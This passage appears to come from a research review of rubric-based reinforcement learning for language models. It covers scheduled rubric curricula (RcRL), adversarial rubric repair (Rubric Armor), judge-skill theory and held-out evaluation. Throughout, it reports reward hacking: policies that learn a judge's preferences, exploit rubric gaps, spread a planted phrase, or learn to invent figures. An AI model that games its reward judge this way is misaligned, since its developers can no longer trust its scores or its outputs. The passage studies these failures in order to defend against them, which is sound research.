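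Shao and colleagues also warn that the training reward is a poor way to choose between runs. Within a run, a higher reward usually meant better benchmark scores, but the runs with the highest rewards were not always the best. They suspect that some policies had learned the training judge's preferences.

### New criteria on a schedule

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, change the rubric on a fixed schedule rather than in response to problems. Their method, RcRL, starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones split the other half equally. Each older criterion therefore counts for 12.5 percent when there are five criteria in total, and about 4 percent when there are 13.

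The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the judge was a frozen copy of the original model. The judge compared the eight responses to each prompt in pairs, one criterion at a time. A response's reward on a criterion was the share of the other responses it beat.

The researchers chose the interval of 100 steps after training policies on one criterion each, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. The policies kept improving on their own criterion, but they overoptimized it, and the overall quality of their stories peaked near step 100 and then declined. RcRL moves on at about the point where the decline begins.

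With the full schedule, stories kept improving for much longer. Averaged over five training runs, the policy's win rate against the original model reached about 75 percent by step 1,300, while policies trained on the whole rubric from the start levelled off between 55 and 65 percent. GPT-5.2, which was not used to compute the reward, judged the comparisons. The main runs had no KL penalty. When Motwani and colleagues added one, the win rate on the same test dropped to 50.5 percent, erasing almost all of the improvement. The learning rate was five times the one in *Rubric Dropout*. RcRL's stability therefore can't be explained by the policy barely changing during training.

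Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories, also preferred the final policy's story to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. They compared only these two models, so their ratings don't show whether RcRL beats a fixed rubric or whether quality peaked earlier in the run.

RcRL changes both the criteria and how the judge scores them. The researchers also tested each change alone. The figures are win rates against the original model on FictionBench, their main test of story writing.

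| Scoring method | All criteria from the start | Criteria added over time |
|---|---|---|
| Each response scored separately | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Responses compared in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the criteria gradually made no useful difference when the judge scored responses separately, and it added 4.3 points when the judge compared them. Each evaluation on FictionBench uses 40 pairs of stories, so 4.3 points is worth fewer than two pairs. Three random orders of the same criteria scored between 73.9 and 81.0 percent, a wider range than the gain from the schedule. (Randomly dropping criteria raised the separate-scoring result from 57.5 to 65.7 percent.)

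The schedule did clearly affect variety. By the end of training, entropy had fallen to 73 percent of its initial value with separate scores and a fixed rubric, and to 93 percent under RcRL. A policy that still writes varied stories has more room to improve, so the schedule might have a larger effect in a longer run than the table shows.

On HealthBench, by contrast, most of RcRL's advantage over a fixed set of general criteria seems to have come from adding criteria gradually. RcRL raised the original model's score by 14.6 percent, gradually adding criteria without pairwise comparison raised it by 13.4 percent, and the fixed general criteria raised it by 8.3 percent. But fixed rubrics written for each prompt raised it by 13.5 percent, so on the full benchmark, changing a general rubric over time worked about as well as writing specific ones at the start. RcRL's lead was much larger on a subset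 whose criteria several physicians had approved, at 25.4 percent against 10.5.

With 13 criteria and 100 steps for each, the schedule runs out at step 1,300. The policy's quality was still high at that point, but we don't know what would happen once there were no new criteria to add. Creative writing may also be an easy test. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training made medical answers worse but improved writing according to both judges.

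### Repairs before training begins

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for weaknesses in a rubric before any policy trains on it. An attacker language model tries to write a bad response that satisfies every criterion. If the judge gives it full marks, a separate model checks whether it has a serious defect. A repair model then rewrites the rubric, and the system accepts the new version only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted repair.

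In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response earns full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1 percent of the time across nine sets of labelled pairs, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 72.8 percent when the researchers kept the extra responses but no longer told the attacker to fool the rubric, so the deliberate attack helped beyond providing more examples. Training with the repaired rubrics also produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

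Preventive repair leaves the reward unchanged during training, so scores from different steps stay comparable. However, it can miss defects that the policy later exploits. The attacker makes only a few attempts at each rubric, while the policy writes hundreds of thousands of responses and each update reinforces whatever scored well. The policy may settle on a trick that no attacker would have tried, such as a stray phrase that happens to raise the judge's score. An attack also tests one prompt at a time, and a repair is triggered only when a bad response gets full marks, so a habit that raises scores slightly on every rubric may never trigger one.

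### What the judge has to notice

All these methods depend on some model recognizing that a response is bad. Motwani and colleagues give a formula that makes the dependence precise. Suppose the policy writes two responses and the judge picks one. The gap is how much better the chosen response is, on average, than a single response picked at random. They prove that

gap = quality diversity × judge skill

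Quality diversity is the average difference in true quality between two responses. Judge skill is the probability that the judge prefers the better response, minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. For a small, idealized update with a pairwise reward, true quality improves by about β/2 times the product of quality diversity and judge skill, where β sets the size of the update.

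If responses differ by 0.2 in quality on average and the judge picks the better one 70 percent of the time, its skill is 0.2 and the gap is 0.04, so training improves the policy. If the policy then learns a style that misleads the judge, and the judge is right only 45 percent of the time, its skill is −0.05 and the gap is −0.01, so further updates make the responses slightly worse. If the responses all become equally good or equally bad, the gap is zero and training does not improve the policy.

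A new criterion can make the judge's skill positive again, but only if it points to a difference the judge can detect. The formula can't be used to find such a criterion, because it includes true quality, which nobody can measure directly during training.

Methods that compare responses can fail to detect a trick that every response uses. DR Tulu's instructions tell GPT-4.1 to leave out any criterion that applies equally to all the responses, which would exclude a trick found in every report on a question. A penalty wouldn't help at that stage either, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group. A trick is therefore easiest to remove while some responses still lack it. That period can be short. In CHERRL, the planted phrase went from 20 to 60 percent of answers in 18 steps. Checking every batch, as DR Tulu does, is much more likely to catch a trick in time than reviewing responses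 between stages.

The model that writes the criteria can also introduce new faults. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests for this with questions that can't be answered from the available evidence. It checks whether a generated rubric scores a dishonest response above one that admits this. For example, if a rubric requires a specific figure when none exists, it would score an invented figure above an honest answer, and a policy trained on it would learn to invent figures. Rewriting rubrics thousands of times during a run gives many chances for such mistakes, and usually no person reads the results.

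A weak model can still do some of this work. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu was built. After 1,000 steps the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the main run. But 84 percent of the gain over the starting policy came from ScholarQA, and the DeepResearchBench score rose by only 0.1 points. The run also stopped before the main run had made most of its progress on the other benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that a small judge could work for a full training run.

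### Scores on a moving scale

Changing the rubric also changes what a score means. RcRL's average training reward can't measure progress, because win rates within a group always average one half, as in the piano example for Kimi K2. The researchers used outside tests instead, including comparisons with the original model's stories.

The instructions in *AMARIS* divide the rubric into anchor criteria, which the system can't change, and adaptive criteria, which it can. They also cap the total reward and advise against drastic changes while training is going well. Because the anchor criteria stay the same, scores on them can be compared from one step to the next. But the policy also trains on these criteria and can learn to exploit them, so an outside test is still needed even when the anchor score rises.

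Developers could also grade the same saved responses with the old and new rubrics each time they change the rubric. In the retirement example, this would show that the revision alone lowered the average by 0.08. That correction applies only to those responses, though. A later policy that never uses sarcasm would lose nothing from the revision, so adding up such corrections over hundreds of changes would soon become unreliable.

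A fixed outside test avoids these problems if it stays separate from the process that rewrites the criteria. If a model reads the failures on the test and writes new criteria to correct them, the test becomes part of the training. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, keep the two apart with three sets of tasks. Their system uses failures on the first set to propose new criteria and changes to an agent's prompts, tools and memory. It adopts a change only if the change raises the score on the second set by more than a fixed margin. The third set is used only for the final measurement, where the average with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 44.2 to 53.7 percent, against 49.2 percent for the best competing method. The system doesn't change the model's weights, so this isn't a test of rubric training, but the same design would work there.

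Their system also handles old criteria more carefully than DR Tulu's does. When a failure stops occurring, the system makes the criterion against it dormant rather than deleting it, and can reactivate it if the failure returns. In policy training, a dormant criterion would let the judge recognize an old trick without rediscovering it.
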